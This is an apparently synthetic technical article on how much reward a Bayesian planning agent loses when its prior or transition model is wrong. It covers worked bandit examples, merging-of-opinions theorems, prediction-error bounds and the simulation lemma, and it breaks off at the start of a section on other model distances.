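# Performance loss bounds for planning with misspecified Bayesian beliefs

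## Planning from a wrong belief, with a small example

Bayesian planning under model uncertainty, a part of decision theory and control theory, deals with an agent that must act over many steps in an environment whose rules it does not fully know. The agent assigns a probability to each environment it thinks possible, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes the results of its actions, and chooses the course of action with the highest expected reward. This maximizes average reward if the initial probabilities are right, but if they are wrong, the agent is planning for the wrong problem and can lose reward without ever noticing, even if it calculates correctly.

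Arumugam and Singh, in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, credit Bellman and Kalaba (1959) with the earliest formulation of this approach. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces the first work to control engineers of the 1960s, who called the problem "dual control" and had the controller explicitly represent its uncertainty about the system.

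### The decision problem

The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, and a transition kernel T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

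The agent acts for H steps, the horizon. In the other common setup, it acts forever, and the weight on its reward is multiplied by a factor γ below 1 at each step. The weights add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which takes the place of H. For γ = 0.9, this sum is 10. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, as in Arumugam and Singh's paper, so total reward cannot exceed H.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total reward from following it. In a known MDP, the agent needs only the current state and the number of steps left to choose an action. In an unknown MDP, the past carries information about the transition kernel, so the agent needs a history-dependent policy, which maps the whole record of states, actions and rewards to the next action. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, define such policies formally and point out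 that they also depend on the prior, an assumption usually left implicit.

The prior is the agent's probability distribution over candidate MDPs before it has any data. Write θ for a candidate and b(θ) for its probability. When the agent takes action a in state s and sees the next state s′, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

b′(θ) = b(θ) · T_θ(s′ | s, a) / (the sum of the same product over all candidates).

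Each observed move shifts probability from candidates that made it unlikely to candidates that made it likely. If every transition probability is unknown, the prior is usually a Dirichlet, which acts as a table of imaginary counts. After each observed move, the agent adds 1 to the matching count. The agent's predicted probability for a next state is that state's share of the counts. A Bayes-optimal policy is a history-dependent policy with the highest expected value under a given prior.

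### A wrong prior is a wrong starting distribution

An agent with a belief over MDPs can be treated as an agent that cannot see part of the state. This is the setting of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent gets only partial or noisy signals of the state and keeps a probability distribution over what the state might be.

Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues (2006), in *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give the full translation. The POMDP's state is the pair (s, θ), where s is the physical state and θ identifies the true MDP. The agent observes s but not θ. At each step, s changes according to T_θ and θ stays fixed. The rewards are the same as in the original problem. Updating the agent's belief about θ by Bayes' rule gives exactly the posterior above.

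Any POMDP can in turn become an ordinary MDP whose state is the belief, since the agent always knows its own belief. The result here is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, with state (s, b) and Bellman equation

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ_s′ P_b(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, b′) ],

where P_b(s′ | s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) T_θ(s′ | s, a) is the average prediction of the candidates and b′ is the posterior after seeing s′. The b′ on the right makes the planner count the value of information. It works out now what it would believe, and do, after each possible outcome. The price is size: with |S| physical states, up to |S|^t belief-states are reachable after t steps, so exact solutions exist only for small problems.

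With finitely many candidates, the hidden part takes finitely many values. *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains* (Brunskill, 2012) used this to find a nearly exact solution to a grid game with 3,840 possible worlds. The resulting policy averaged 0.656, compared with 0.478 for a planner that adds a bonus for uncertain actions. With two candidates, the belief is a single number, as in the two-state bandit problems of *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025).

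The prior enters this construction only through the initial distribution, which *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes as p(s₀)p(θ), the distribution of the starting state times the prior. An agent with a wrong prior over correct models therefore has the wrong initial distribution for the POMDP, but the correct kernel, rewards and observations.

Results about POMDPs with a wrong initial distribution therefore apply here, though some are uninformative. Kara and Yüksel review theorems on "filter stability", under which a wrongly initialised belief converges to the right one as observations come in. One theorem multiplies its bound on the expected error by (1 − δ(T))(2 − δ(Q)) at each step, where δ(T) measures how weakly the hidden state depends on its past and δ(Q) measures how similar the observations from different states are. The identity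 of the true MDP never changes, so δ(T) is 0, the factor is at least 1, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the error shrinks. Any correction has to come from informative observations, and the agent's actions determine whether it gets them.

Another consequence is that for any fixed policy π, value is linear in the prior:

V(π; P) = Σ_θ P(θ) · V(π; θ).

A change of prior alters the weights and leaves the value in each world alone.

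### The safe action and the untried one

At each of ten steps, an agent chooses between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other action, which the agent has not tried, always gives 1 in world G and 0 in world B, so trying it once reveals which world the agent is in. Let p be the probability of G.

If the agent never tries, it earns 10 × 0.5 = 5. If it tries at the first step, it earns 10 in world G, because it stays with the new action. In world B it earns 0 once and then 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. The expected total is

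10p + 4.5(1 − p) = 4.5 + 5.5p,

which is at least 5 when p is at least 0.5/5.5 = 1/11, or about 0.091. Waiting does not help. With k steps left, a try gains ((k + 1)p − 1)/2 over never trying, and that figure falls as k falls. The agent should try at once or not at all.

Suppose 12% of such machines are of type G, so the true probability of G is 0.12, but the agent believes it is 0.08. An agent with the right prior would try, and would earn 4.5 + 5.5 × 0.12 = 5.16 on average. This agent plays safe for all ten steps because 0.08 is below 1/11, and it earns 5. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 in both worlds, so Bayes' rule multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and the belief is still 0.08 at the end. The agent also earns exactly the 5 it predicted, so it has no evidence that its prior is wrong.

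Discounting with γ = 0.9 gives the same numbers. Playing safe forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. A try is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in world G and 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 in world B, so we compare 4.5 + 5.5p with 5, and the threshold is still 1/11. In general the threshold is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which equals 1/(H + 1) where H = 1/(1 − γ).

The threshold falls as the horizon grows. At H = 12 it is 1/13, about 0.077, and an agent that believes 0.08 does try. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the common view that over a very long horizon the prior needs only a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability on the true environment. This holds in the example as H grows. With γ fixed at 0.9, however, the threshold stays at 1/11, and an agent with a grain of truth of 0.08 plays safe forever.

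Economists and statisticians call this kind of problem a one-armed bandit. *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009) studies a noisier version, in which a safe arm gives 0 and a risky arm gives random rewards that average 1 if the arm is good and −1 if it is bad. The best rule is again to use the risky arm while the posterior probability that it is good stays above a cut-off, then switch permanently to the safe arm. Because the rewards are noisy, evidence arrives gradually, and a run of bad luck can end the experiment even when the risky arm is good.

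A planner can also fail to try the unknown action because of how it plans, even if its prior is correct. Many practical algorithms hold the belief fixed while they plan, a shortcut that Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, call the mean MDP. Without an exploration bonus, such a planner compares an average reward of p per step from the untried action with 0.5 from the safe one, so its threshold for trying is p = 1/2. At p = 0.12, it plays safe. The loss of 0.16 above comes from the wrong prior instead, because that agent plans without any shortcut.

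### Value loss and regret

Papers in this area measure shortfalls against different standards, and their numbers are not comparable until the standard is clear.

Let P be the true prior and Q the agent's prior. The value loss is the value of the Bayes-optimal policy for P minus the value of the policy planned from Q, with both values computed under P. In the example, it is 5.16 − 5 = 0.16.

Regret is how much less an agent earns than one that knows the true MDP from the start. The informed agent earns 10 in world G and 5 in world B. An agent that never tries has regret 5 in G and 0 in B, so its Bayes regret, the average over the true prior, is 0.12 × 5 = 0.6. The agent with the right prior wastes one step in B, which gives it a regret of 0.5 there and a Bayes regret of 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44. The difference, 0.6 − 0.44 = 0.16, is the value loss.

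The remaining 0.44 comes from not knowing the world, and a correct prior does not remove it. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes that a Bayes-adaptive policy cannot be expected to beat the optimal policy for the known MDP, and that the two perform equally well when, for example, the prior puts all its weight on the true model. A bound on regret therefore also bounds value loss, often loosely, but value loss can be small while regret is large.

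Definitions of regret vary. Ma and Lee add up, over all steps, the gap between the optimal value of the current state and the value of the agent's current policy from that state. With γ = 0.9, the agent that plays safe in world G has a gap of 5 at every step, so its regret after T steps is 5T, although its total discounted reward falls short by only 5. Simchowitz and colleagues study posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one world from its posterior and acts optimally for that world. They compare this algorithm under the wrong prior with the same algorithm under the right prior. Posterior sampling is not Bayes-optimal in general, so the difference is not a value loss, and a wrong prior may even help.

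The error in the agent's forecast is different from its value loss. If the agent believes p = 0.5 when the truth is 0.12, it expects 4.5 + 2.75 = 7.25 and gets 5.16. The forecast is off by more than 2, but the value loss is zero because trying was still the right decision. Kara and Yüksel ask separately whether the optimal cost computed from a wrong model approaches the true optimal cost as the model improves, and whether the policy computed from that model performs well in the true system.

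### Three ways for a belief to be wrong

**The prior is wrong and the models are right.** The agent with 0.08 in place of 0.12 describes G and B correctly but is wrong about how common they are. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) studies a recent instance, in which a controller is trained on tasks from one prior, frozen, and deployed on tasks from another. The controller's success rate and stopping time in each individual task do not change, so by the linearity shown above, its performance under the new prior is the average of those per-task figures, weighted by the new prior.

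**The transition probabilities inside the models are wrong.** Brunskill draws two small worlds beside the versions an agent might have estimated from limited data, where a probability of 0.53 has become 0.51 and one of 0.6 has become 0.7. Models fitted to data normally have such errors, which harm both the agent's planning and its belief updates because it uses the same probabilities for both.

The example shows both effects. Suppose the agent has the correct prior, 0.12, but its model of G says the untried action yields 1 with probability 0.9 at each use, when in fact it always does. The agent calculates that a first try succeeds with probability 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.108, in which case the total reward is 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1. The try fails with probability 0.892, and the agent then does best to return to the safe action, which yields 4.5 over the remaining steps. The expected total is 4.997, just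 under the 5 it gets by playing safe from the start. The agent therefore plays safe and loses the same 0.16 as before, even though its prior is correct.

Suppose the error is reversed, so that a try in world G actually succeeds nine times in ten but always succeeds in the agent's model. If the first try fails by bad luck, Bayes' rule sets the probability of G to zero, and the agent treats the failure as proof that it is not in G.

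**The hypotheses exclude the true world.** Suppose the true world is a third one, C, where the untried action gives a reward of 0 on its first use and 1 on every later use. An agent that considers only G and B, with p = 0.12, tries the action once, sees 0 and becomes certain that it is in B. It then returns to the safe action, where every observation is consistent with B, and gets a total reward of 4.5 when 9 was available.

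An observation can also be impossible under every candidate. If the untried action returned a reward of 0.3, Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero, because both G and B give that reward probability zero. Simchowitz and colleagues allow any posterior in such cases and suggest the original prior as a default.

Strictly, an agent with slightly wrong transition probabilities also has no true hypothesis in its set, but treating the cases separately is useful in practice. When each model is an inaccurate version of a real world, we can compare the two entry by entry and study how the loss grows with the discrepancy. World C has no corresponding model in the agent's set, so we can't make this comparison and can only ask which wrong hypothesis the agent ends up believing.

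### How large an error is

Three measures of distance between probability distributions recur in the bounds.

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Under the priors (0.12, 0.88) and (0.08, 0.92) over G and B, the probability of G differs by 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04, and no event differs by more. TV also bounds differences in expectations, because if a quantity ranges over an interval of length L, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most L × TV. The policy "try at once" is worth 10 in G and 4.5 in B, so L = 5.5. Its expected value is 5.16 under the first prior and 4.94 under the second, a difference of 0.22, which equals the bound 5.5 × 0.04.

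Simchowitz and colleagues define TV in this way. Kara and Yüksel use a norm twice as large, defined as the greatest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions with values between −1 and 1. For the same two priors this norm is 0.08, attained by the function equal to 1 on G and −1 on B. Here TV means the version over events, which runs from 0 to 1. A constant that multiplies the larger norm therefore doubles when the bound is written in terms of TV.

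KL divergence is the expected log-ratio of the true probability to the model's probability. Here, with natural logarithms, it is

0.12 ln(0.12/0.08) + 0.88 ln(0.88/0.92) ≈ 0.0095.

Swapping the two priors changes the KL divergence to about 0.0085, so the order matters. KL divergence measures errors of prediction, and by Pinsker's inequality, TV is never more than √(KL/2). With the priors in their original order, this bound is 0.069, and the actual TV is 0.04. If the agent gave G probability zero, the TV would be only 0.12, but the KL divergence would be infinite, because it is finite only if the agent gives some probability to everything that can happen.

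Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, given a chosen distance between outcomes. Suppose G and B are 1 apart because their payoffs differ by 1. Turning one prior into the other then means moving 0.04 of the mass a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is again 0.04. The measure is more useful when states are continuous. Suppose a robot arm always moves 10 centimetres and the model predicts 11. The true and predicted distributions share no outcome, so their TV is 1, the maximum, and their KL divergence is infinite. Their Wasserstein distance is 1 centimetre, which is much closer to how an engineer would describe the error.

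None of these distances determines the value loss. The example shows how far they can diverge, with H = 10 throughout:

| True probability of G | Agent's belief | Agent's decision | Earned | Best possible | Value loss | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.08 | never tries | 5.00 | 5.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.08 | 0.12 | tries | 4.94 | 5.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.12 | 0.50 | tries | 5.16 | 5.16 | 0 | 0.38 |
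| 0.50 | 0.08 | never tries | 5.00 | 7.25 | 2.25 | 0.42 |

An error in the belief, however large, causes a loss only if it puts the belief and the true probability on opposite sides of 1/11. The loss is then 5.5 times the distance from the true probability to 1/11. That distance is at most TV, so the loss is at most 5.5 × TV, or (H + 1)/2 × TV for a general horizon. Too much optimism about G loses at most 0.5, because an agent that wrongly tries learns after one step which world it is in. An agent that wrongly refuses has no such limit, because it learns nothing and keeps losing reward at every step.

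## 1962 to 1994: whether evidence corrects a wrong prior

The agent that refuses the untried action keeps its wrong belief because it observes nothing that bears on that belief. Bayesians have usually expected data to correct a poor prior. Stewart and Nielsen (2018), in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, describe this expectation as the standard reply to the complaint that priors are subjective. According to this reply, agents with sufficiently similar priors who see the same growing evidence end up agreeing. The reply rests on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, which Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

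### The merging theorem

An observer watches an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, … without influencing it. Let P be the true probability law of the whole sequence and Q the law the observer assigns to it. If the observer has a prior b over candidate laws P_θ, then Q = Σ_θ b(θ) P_θ, and updating b by Bayes' rule amounts to conditioning Q on the observations so far.

"Not too opinionated" stands for a condition called absolute continuity: every event that has probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. In other words, the observer rules out nothing that could happen. Blackwell and Dubins proved that in this case, with P-probability 1,

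sup over A of | P(A | x₁, …, x_t) − Q(A | x₁, …, x_t) | → 0 as t → ∞,

where A ranges over all events, including events about the infinite future. The total variation distance between the true forecast of everything still to come and the observer's forecast therefore goes to zero. This is what "merging" means. If absolute continuity holds in both directions, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* adds, two observers with laws P and Q each assign probability 1 to their own eventual agreement.

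The proof uses the likelihood ratio L_t = P(x₁, …, x_t) / Q(x₁, …, x_t). Each new observation x multiplies it by P(x | past)/Q(x | past). Averaged under Q, this factor is Σ_x P(x | past) = 1, so the expected next value of L equals its present value. A nonnegative quantity with this property (a martingale) converges with probability 1 to a limit L_∞. Absolute continuity ensures that L_∞ is finite and positive when the data come from P. L_∞/L_t is the ratio of the probabilities that P and Q assign to the rest of the sequence after t observations. Once L_t is close to its limit, this ratio is close to 1 and the forecasts nearly agree.

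Absolute continuity requires more than giving positive probability to every finite record that could occur. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 2/3 (the true law P), but the observer is certain that the probability is 1/3 (the believed law Q). Both laws give positive probability to every finite record of tosses. But the event "the long-run share of heads is greater than 1/2" has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, so absolute continuity fails. Because the observer is certain, the forecast stays at 1/3 however many tosses are seen.

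An observer whose prior covers every possible bias of the coin can also fail the condition. One example is the Dirichlet prior with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, which spreads belief evenly over all biases between 0 and 1. After k heads in n tosses, an observer with this prior forecasts heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), which converges to 2/3. Yet at every finite time the observer gives probability zero to the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly 2/3, which has probability one under P. The observer's forecasts of the infinite future therefore never merge with the truth, although the forecast of the next toss becomes arbitrarily accurate.

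### A grain of truth, and merging over a short future

Two papers by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer adapted the theorem to agents who act. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) consider players in an infinitely repeated game who update their beliefs about their opponents' strategies by Bayes' rule. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies chosen, the players learn to predict future play accurately. Since each player maximizes expected payoff, play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

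The simplest form of compatibility is a grain of truth. The observer's law is then a mixture

Q = wP + (1 − w)R,

with a positive weight w on the true law and the remaining weight on some other law R. Absolute continuity follows at once, because Q(A) = 0 forces wP(A) = 0. The reverse does not hold. Suppose heads has probability 2/3 until the first tail and 1/2 from then on, while the observer assumes a fair coin throughout. A tail comes eventually, after which the observer is exactly right, so P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. But on a run of t heads the ratio Q/P is (3/4)^t, which falls below any positive w.

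The even-handed Dirichlet observer succeeds only in a weaker sense. In *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (working paper 1992, journal version 1994), Kalai and Lehrer study several senses of merging. Weak merging requires only that, for each fixed d, the forecasts of the next d observations converge. The Dirichlet observer meets this requirement for every bias of the coin.

If an agent discounts future rewards, weak merging is enough for it to evaluate the policy it is following. With γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight, so an agent that forecasts those 44 steps well can misjudge its expected reward only slightly, whatever it believes about later steps.

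How often real priors satisfy these conditions is open to dispute. *Rational Learning* assumes compatibility, which an agent can't check without knowing the truth. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) considers two agents who draw their priors at random and then watch the same infinite sequence of zeros and ones. Under a very permissive definition of a random draw, the probability that the two have any chance of merging even weakly is zero. Two agents do merge, however, if both give positive weight to every model on the same countable list, because each agent's law is then absolutely continuous with respect to the other's. So the choice of list matters much more than the weights, at least for long-run forecasting.

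### A finite bound on total prediction error

Merging is a result about the limit and does not specify a time by which the forecasts are good. A grain of truth also yields a finite bound, which can be derived in three steps.

Because Q contains P with weight w, every record of n observations satisfies Q(x₁, …, x_n) ≥ w · P(x₁, …, x_n), and therefore

ln [ P(x₁, …, x_n) / Q(x₁, …, x_n) ] ≤ ln(1/w).

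The probability of a record is the product of the one-step probabilities, so the left side is a sum of one-step log-ratios:

Σ_t ln [ P(x_t | past) / Q(x_t | past) ] ≤ ln(1/w).

Now average under P. Given the past, the expected value of each log-ratio is the KL divergence between the true forecast of the next observation and the observer's forecast. Call it KL_t. Then

E_P [ KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_n ] ≤ ln(1/w) for every n.

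For w = 0.01 the bound is ln 100 ≈ 4.61, however many predictions the observer makes. Cutting the weight by a factor of a hundred, to 0.0001, only doubles the bound to 9.21, so a prior that is wrong by that factor makes predictions only modestly worse.

Pinsker's inequality converts this into a bound on total variation distance. The expected sum of the squared one-step distances is at most ½ ln(1/w), or 2.30 for w = 0.01. Each distance above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that sum, so the expected number of forecasts with an error above 0.1 is at most 230. For errors above 0.5, the bound is about 9.

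A simpler bound applies if the true sequence is deterministic and the observer always guesses the outcome it thinks most probable. Whenever the guess is wrong, the actual outcome had probability at most 1/2, so the probability that Q gives to the true record at least halves. That probability never falls below w, so the observer makes at most log₂(1/w) wrong guesses. With w = 0.01, it makes at most six.

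The bound ln(1/w) is also exact in some cases. If one hypothesis predicts only 1s, the other predicts only 0s, and the true one has prior weight 0.01, the first prediction has a KL error of ln 100. The first observation then rules out the false hypothesis, so all later errors are zero.

A continuous prior such as the Dirichlet gives each exact bias zero weight, so ln(1/w) is infinite and the argument needs a small change. The even-handed Dirichlet observer gives every record of n tosses at least 1/(n + 1) of its true probability. The same three steps then bound the total expected error by ln(n + 1), which is 6.9 after 1,000 tosses. The total can keep growing, but the average error per toss goes to zero.

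*The speed of rational learning* (1999) proves that, under absolute continuity, the error of short-term forecasts shrinks at the rate 1/√t, except on a set of times whose share of all times goes to zero. With a grain of truth, the bound above explains this rate, because it makes the sum of squared errors finite with probability 1, whereas errors of size c/√t at a fixed fraction of times would make that sum infinite. The paper also proves a partial converse, that absolute continuity must hold if weak merging happens as fast as 1/t.

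### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

All of this assumes that the observer's hypotheses include the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, dropped this assumption and showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior still concentrates on a set called the asymptotic carrier. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a general version for independent draws from a fixed distribution, in which the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses in the prior's support with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

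For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8, and an observer considers only two hypotheses, 0.6 and 0.99. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.99 ≈ 0.61, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.01 = 40. Ten typical tosses, eight heads and two tails, multiply the odds by about 29. In general, each observation changes the log-odds between two hypotheses, on average, by the difference between their KL divergences from the truth. Here the divergences are 0.092 for 0.6 and 0.429 for 0.99, so the log-odds in favour of 0.6 rise by an average of 0.337 per toss. Even if the observer starts with only 1% on 0.6, the two hypotheses become equally likely after about 14 tosses on average, and the probability of 0.99 then quickly falls towards zero.

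The prior weights no longer affect the forecast, but it stays wrong by 0.2. The posterior favors 0.6 even though 0.99 is slightly closer to the true probability of 0.8, with an error of 0.19. KL divergence penalizes 0.99 heavily because that hypothesis gives tails a probability of only 0.01.

The posterior can also settle on the hypothesis that leads to worse decisions. Suppose that before each toss the observer chooses between a sure reward of 0.7 and a bet that pays 1 on heads, which is worth 0.8 on average. An observer who believed the probability of heads was 0.99 would take the bet. But the posterior settles on 0.6, so this observer takes the sure reward and from then on loses an average of 0.1 per toss.

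Berk pointed out that the asymptotic carrier may contain several hypotheses and gave an example in which the posterior never converges. The same happens when an observer of a fair coin considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6. The two are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the log-odds follow a random walk. Starting from even odds, a surplus of 12 heads makes the observer more than 99% sure of 0.6, and a surplus of 12 tails makes it equally sure of 0.4. With probability 1, both happen infinitely often. When an agent's actions affect what it sees, which hypothesis is closest to the truth can also depend on the agent's policy.

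### Correct forecasts and a bad decision

Good forecasts limit the losses of an observer who only places bets. Suppose the observer bets on each observation, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and sees the outcome whatever the bet. If its forecast is at total variation distance TV_t from the truth, it can overrate its chosen bet and underrate the best one by at most TV_t each, so it loses at most 2 × TV_t in expectation relative to the best bet. Given the bound on the squared distances, the expected total loss over n bets is at most √(2n ln(1/w)). With w = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the bound is 96, or less than 0.1 per bet, and the bound per bet keeps falling as n grows.

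An agent in an unknown MDP doesn't get this protection, because its actions affect what it observes. Under a fixed policy π, the true world and the agent's prior each define a probability distribution over histories of actions, states and rewards. The merging theorem and the ln(1/w) bound apply to these two distributions. If the prior has a grain of truth, the agent therefore learns to predict the results of following π, including the reward it will earn, but it may learn nothing about the results of any other policy.

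To see where the loss enters, write P for the true world, Q for the agent's belief, π for the policy that is best under Q and π* for the policy that is best under P. Then

V(π*; P) − V(π; P) = [V(π*; P) − V(π*; Q)] + [V(π*; Q) − V(π; Q)] + [V(π; Q) − V(π; P)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π is optimal under Q. The last bracket is the agent's error about its own policy, which goes to zero as the forecasts merge. The first bracket is the agent's error about π*, a policy it is not following, and none of the theorems above bounds that error.

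Suppose world G is true in the ten-step example and the agent gives it probability 0.08. The agent plays safe and its forecasts are perfect from the start, so its total KL error is zero. The prior's grain of truth of 0.08 only guarantees a total of at most ln(1/0.08) ≈ 2.53. But the agent values trying at 4.94 when it is worth 10, so the brackets in the equation above are 5.06, −0.06 and 0, which add up to a loss of 5, half of the attainable reward.

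The discounting agent with γ = 0.9 never explores because of its prior, so a longer run of observations doesn't help it. A single try would use up the whole 2.53 of prediction error in one step and make the agent certain of G.

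## 1997 to 2009: the cost of one wrong transition model

The theorems on forecasting bound an agent's error about the policy it follows, but not its error about a better policy it passes over. Bounding both errors requires an assumption about actions the agent never tries. The simplest such assumption is that the agent plans from a single model whose transition probabilities are close to the true ones at every state and action. The agent then has no prior and does not learn, and the problem is to bound how much reward it can lose because of a fixed error in the model.

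### The simulation lemma

The standard result on planning with a wrong transition model is the simulation lemma, from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), which they had drafted by January 1998. The version used today is simpler and takes only a few lines to derive.

Let T be the true transition kernel and T̂ the agent's model, and suppose the two next-state distributions are within δ of each other in TV at every state and action. The agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Fix any policy π. Write V_k(s) for its true value from state s with k steps left, V̂_k(s) for the value the model predicts, and a for the action π takes. The immediate reward cancels, and adding and subtracting one term gives

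V_k(s) − V̂_k(s) = Σ_s′ [T(s′ | s, a) − T̂(s′ | s, a)] · V_{k−1}(s′) + Σ_s′ T̂(s′ | s, a) · [V_{k−1}(s′) − V̂_{k−1}(s′)].

The first sum compares the average of V_{k−1} under two distributions. V_{k−1} lies between 0 and k − 1, so this sum is at most (k − 1)δ. The second sum is an average of the errors with k − 1 steps left, so it is at most the largest of them, D_{k−1}. Therefore

D_k ≤ (k − 1)δ + D_{k−1}.

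With one step left, no transition matters and D₁ = 0. Adding up the steps gives

D_H ≤ δ · (1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = H(H − 1)δ/2.

With discounting, the same argument gives D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γD, so D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)². *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) and *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) state this bound with an extra 2 in the denominator because they measure the model's error in a norm twice as large as TV.

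The lemma bounds the error in evaluating one policy. The loss from planning is the sum of the three brackets from the end of the previous section, with the model in place of the belief Q. The middle bracket is never positive, and the lemma now bounds the other two, because the model is accurate even for actions the agent doesn't take. The policy planned from the wrong model therefore loses at most H(H − 1)δ, or 2γδ/(1 − γ)² with discounting. For ten steps and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10.

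One factor of H counts the steps at which the model can be wrong. The other is the reward the agent can still collect at each of those steps, since a single misjudged transition can affect everything that follows. An error in the rewards has only the first factor, so if the model misstates each reward by up to ε, the predicted value is off by at most Hε. In the example with the safe and the untried action, the loss from an error in the prior was at most (H + 1)/2 times its TV, which is also linear in the horizon. The prior enters the problem only once, at the start, whereas the agent uses the transition kernel at every step.

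The recursion takes the worst case at each state. Without that step it becomes an exact identity, which Jamieson gives in lecture notes from the University of Washington. The identity adds up γ Σ_s′ (T − T̂)V^π(s′) over the states along the path that π follows in the model, discounting as usual. An error at a state that π never reaches in the model contributes nothing, and neither does an error that only moves probability between states of equal value. So the lemma's bound can be very loose for a particular model, even where its constant is right for the worst one.

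### Whether the squared horizon is real

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it runs and nothing once it breaks. Setting A never breaks it, and setting B breaks it with probability 0.02 at each step. The agent's model gives a breakdown probability of 0.01 for both settings, so δ = 0.01 and the agent has no reason to prefer A. If the agent always uses B, it earns 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98⁹ ≈ 9.15 over ten steps, compared with 10 under A. The loss is 0.85, close to the bound of 0.9. When δ is small, the bound therefore needs both the square of the horizon and the factor of two.

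They can't hold for large δ or long horizons, because no agent can lose more than the total reward. Lobel and Parr found the exact limit for evaluating a policy. Start the true system and the model in the same state and ask how much probability the two state distributions have in common after t steps. At each step, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the shared probability stays shared, so the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − δ)^t. The two systems earn the same on the overlap, so the expected rewards at step t differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^t. The usual recursion in effect uses tδ instead, which grows past 1. With discounting, the sum of the sharper terms is

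1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)) = γδ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)].

A machine that never breaks, with a model that breaks it with probability δ per step, has exactly this error. Some values show when the difference matters:

| γ | δ | Standard bound | Exact worst case | Largest possible total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 100 |
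| 0.99 | 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 | 100 |

The worst-case error grows with the square of the horizon as long as δ is well below 1 − γ, meaning the model is unlikely to go wrong even once within the effective horizon. For larger δ, the standard bound becomes uninformative, and the worst-case error itself levels off near the total reward. A model with a 10% error at every step is close to useless for planning a hundred steps ahead, unless the problem has some helpful structure.

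Kearns and Singh set a much stricter condition. To keep the value error within ε, they required each transition probability to be within α of the truth, with α of order (ε/(NTG))², where N is the number of states, T the number of steps and G the largest possible return. The square comes from their proof, which sets aside every path that uses a very unlikely transition and treats the error on the remaining paths as a percentage. With 100 states, ten steps, G = 10 and ε = 1, α must be around 10⁻⁸, ignoring the constant, while the derivation above allows about 4 × 10⁻⁴.

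The difference mattered because they needed to decide when a learning agent has seen enough of a state to trust its estimates there. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of visits, so a squared accuracy requirement becomes a fourth power in the number of visits. Their algorithm counts a state as "known" after a number of visits proportional to (NTG/ε)⁴, which is polynomial, and that was all they needed. Lobel and Parr trace the change to measuring the whole next-state distribution at once to 2003 work by Kakade, Kearns and Langford.

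### Other distances between models

Total variation (TV) distance ignores how far a wrong prediction is from the true state. For a deterministic system such as the robot arm, any error in the predicted state makes the TV distance 1, and the simulation lemma gives no useful bound. Müller (1997, *Mathematics of Operations Research*) dealt with this by choosing the distance to suit the value function.

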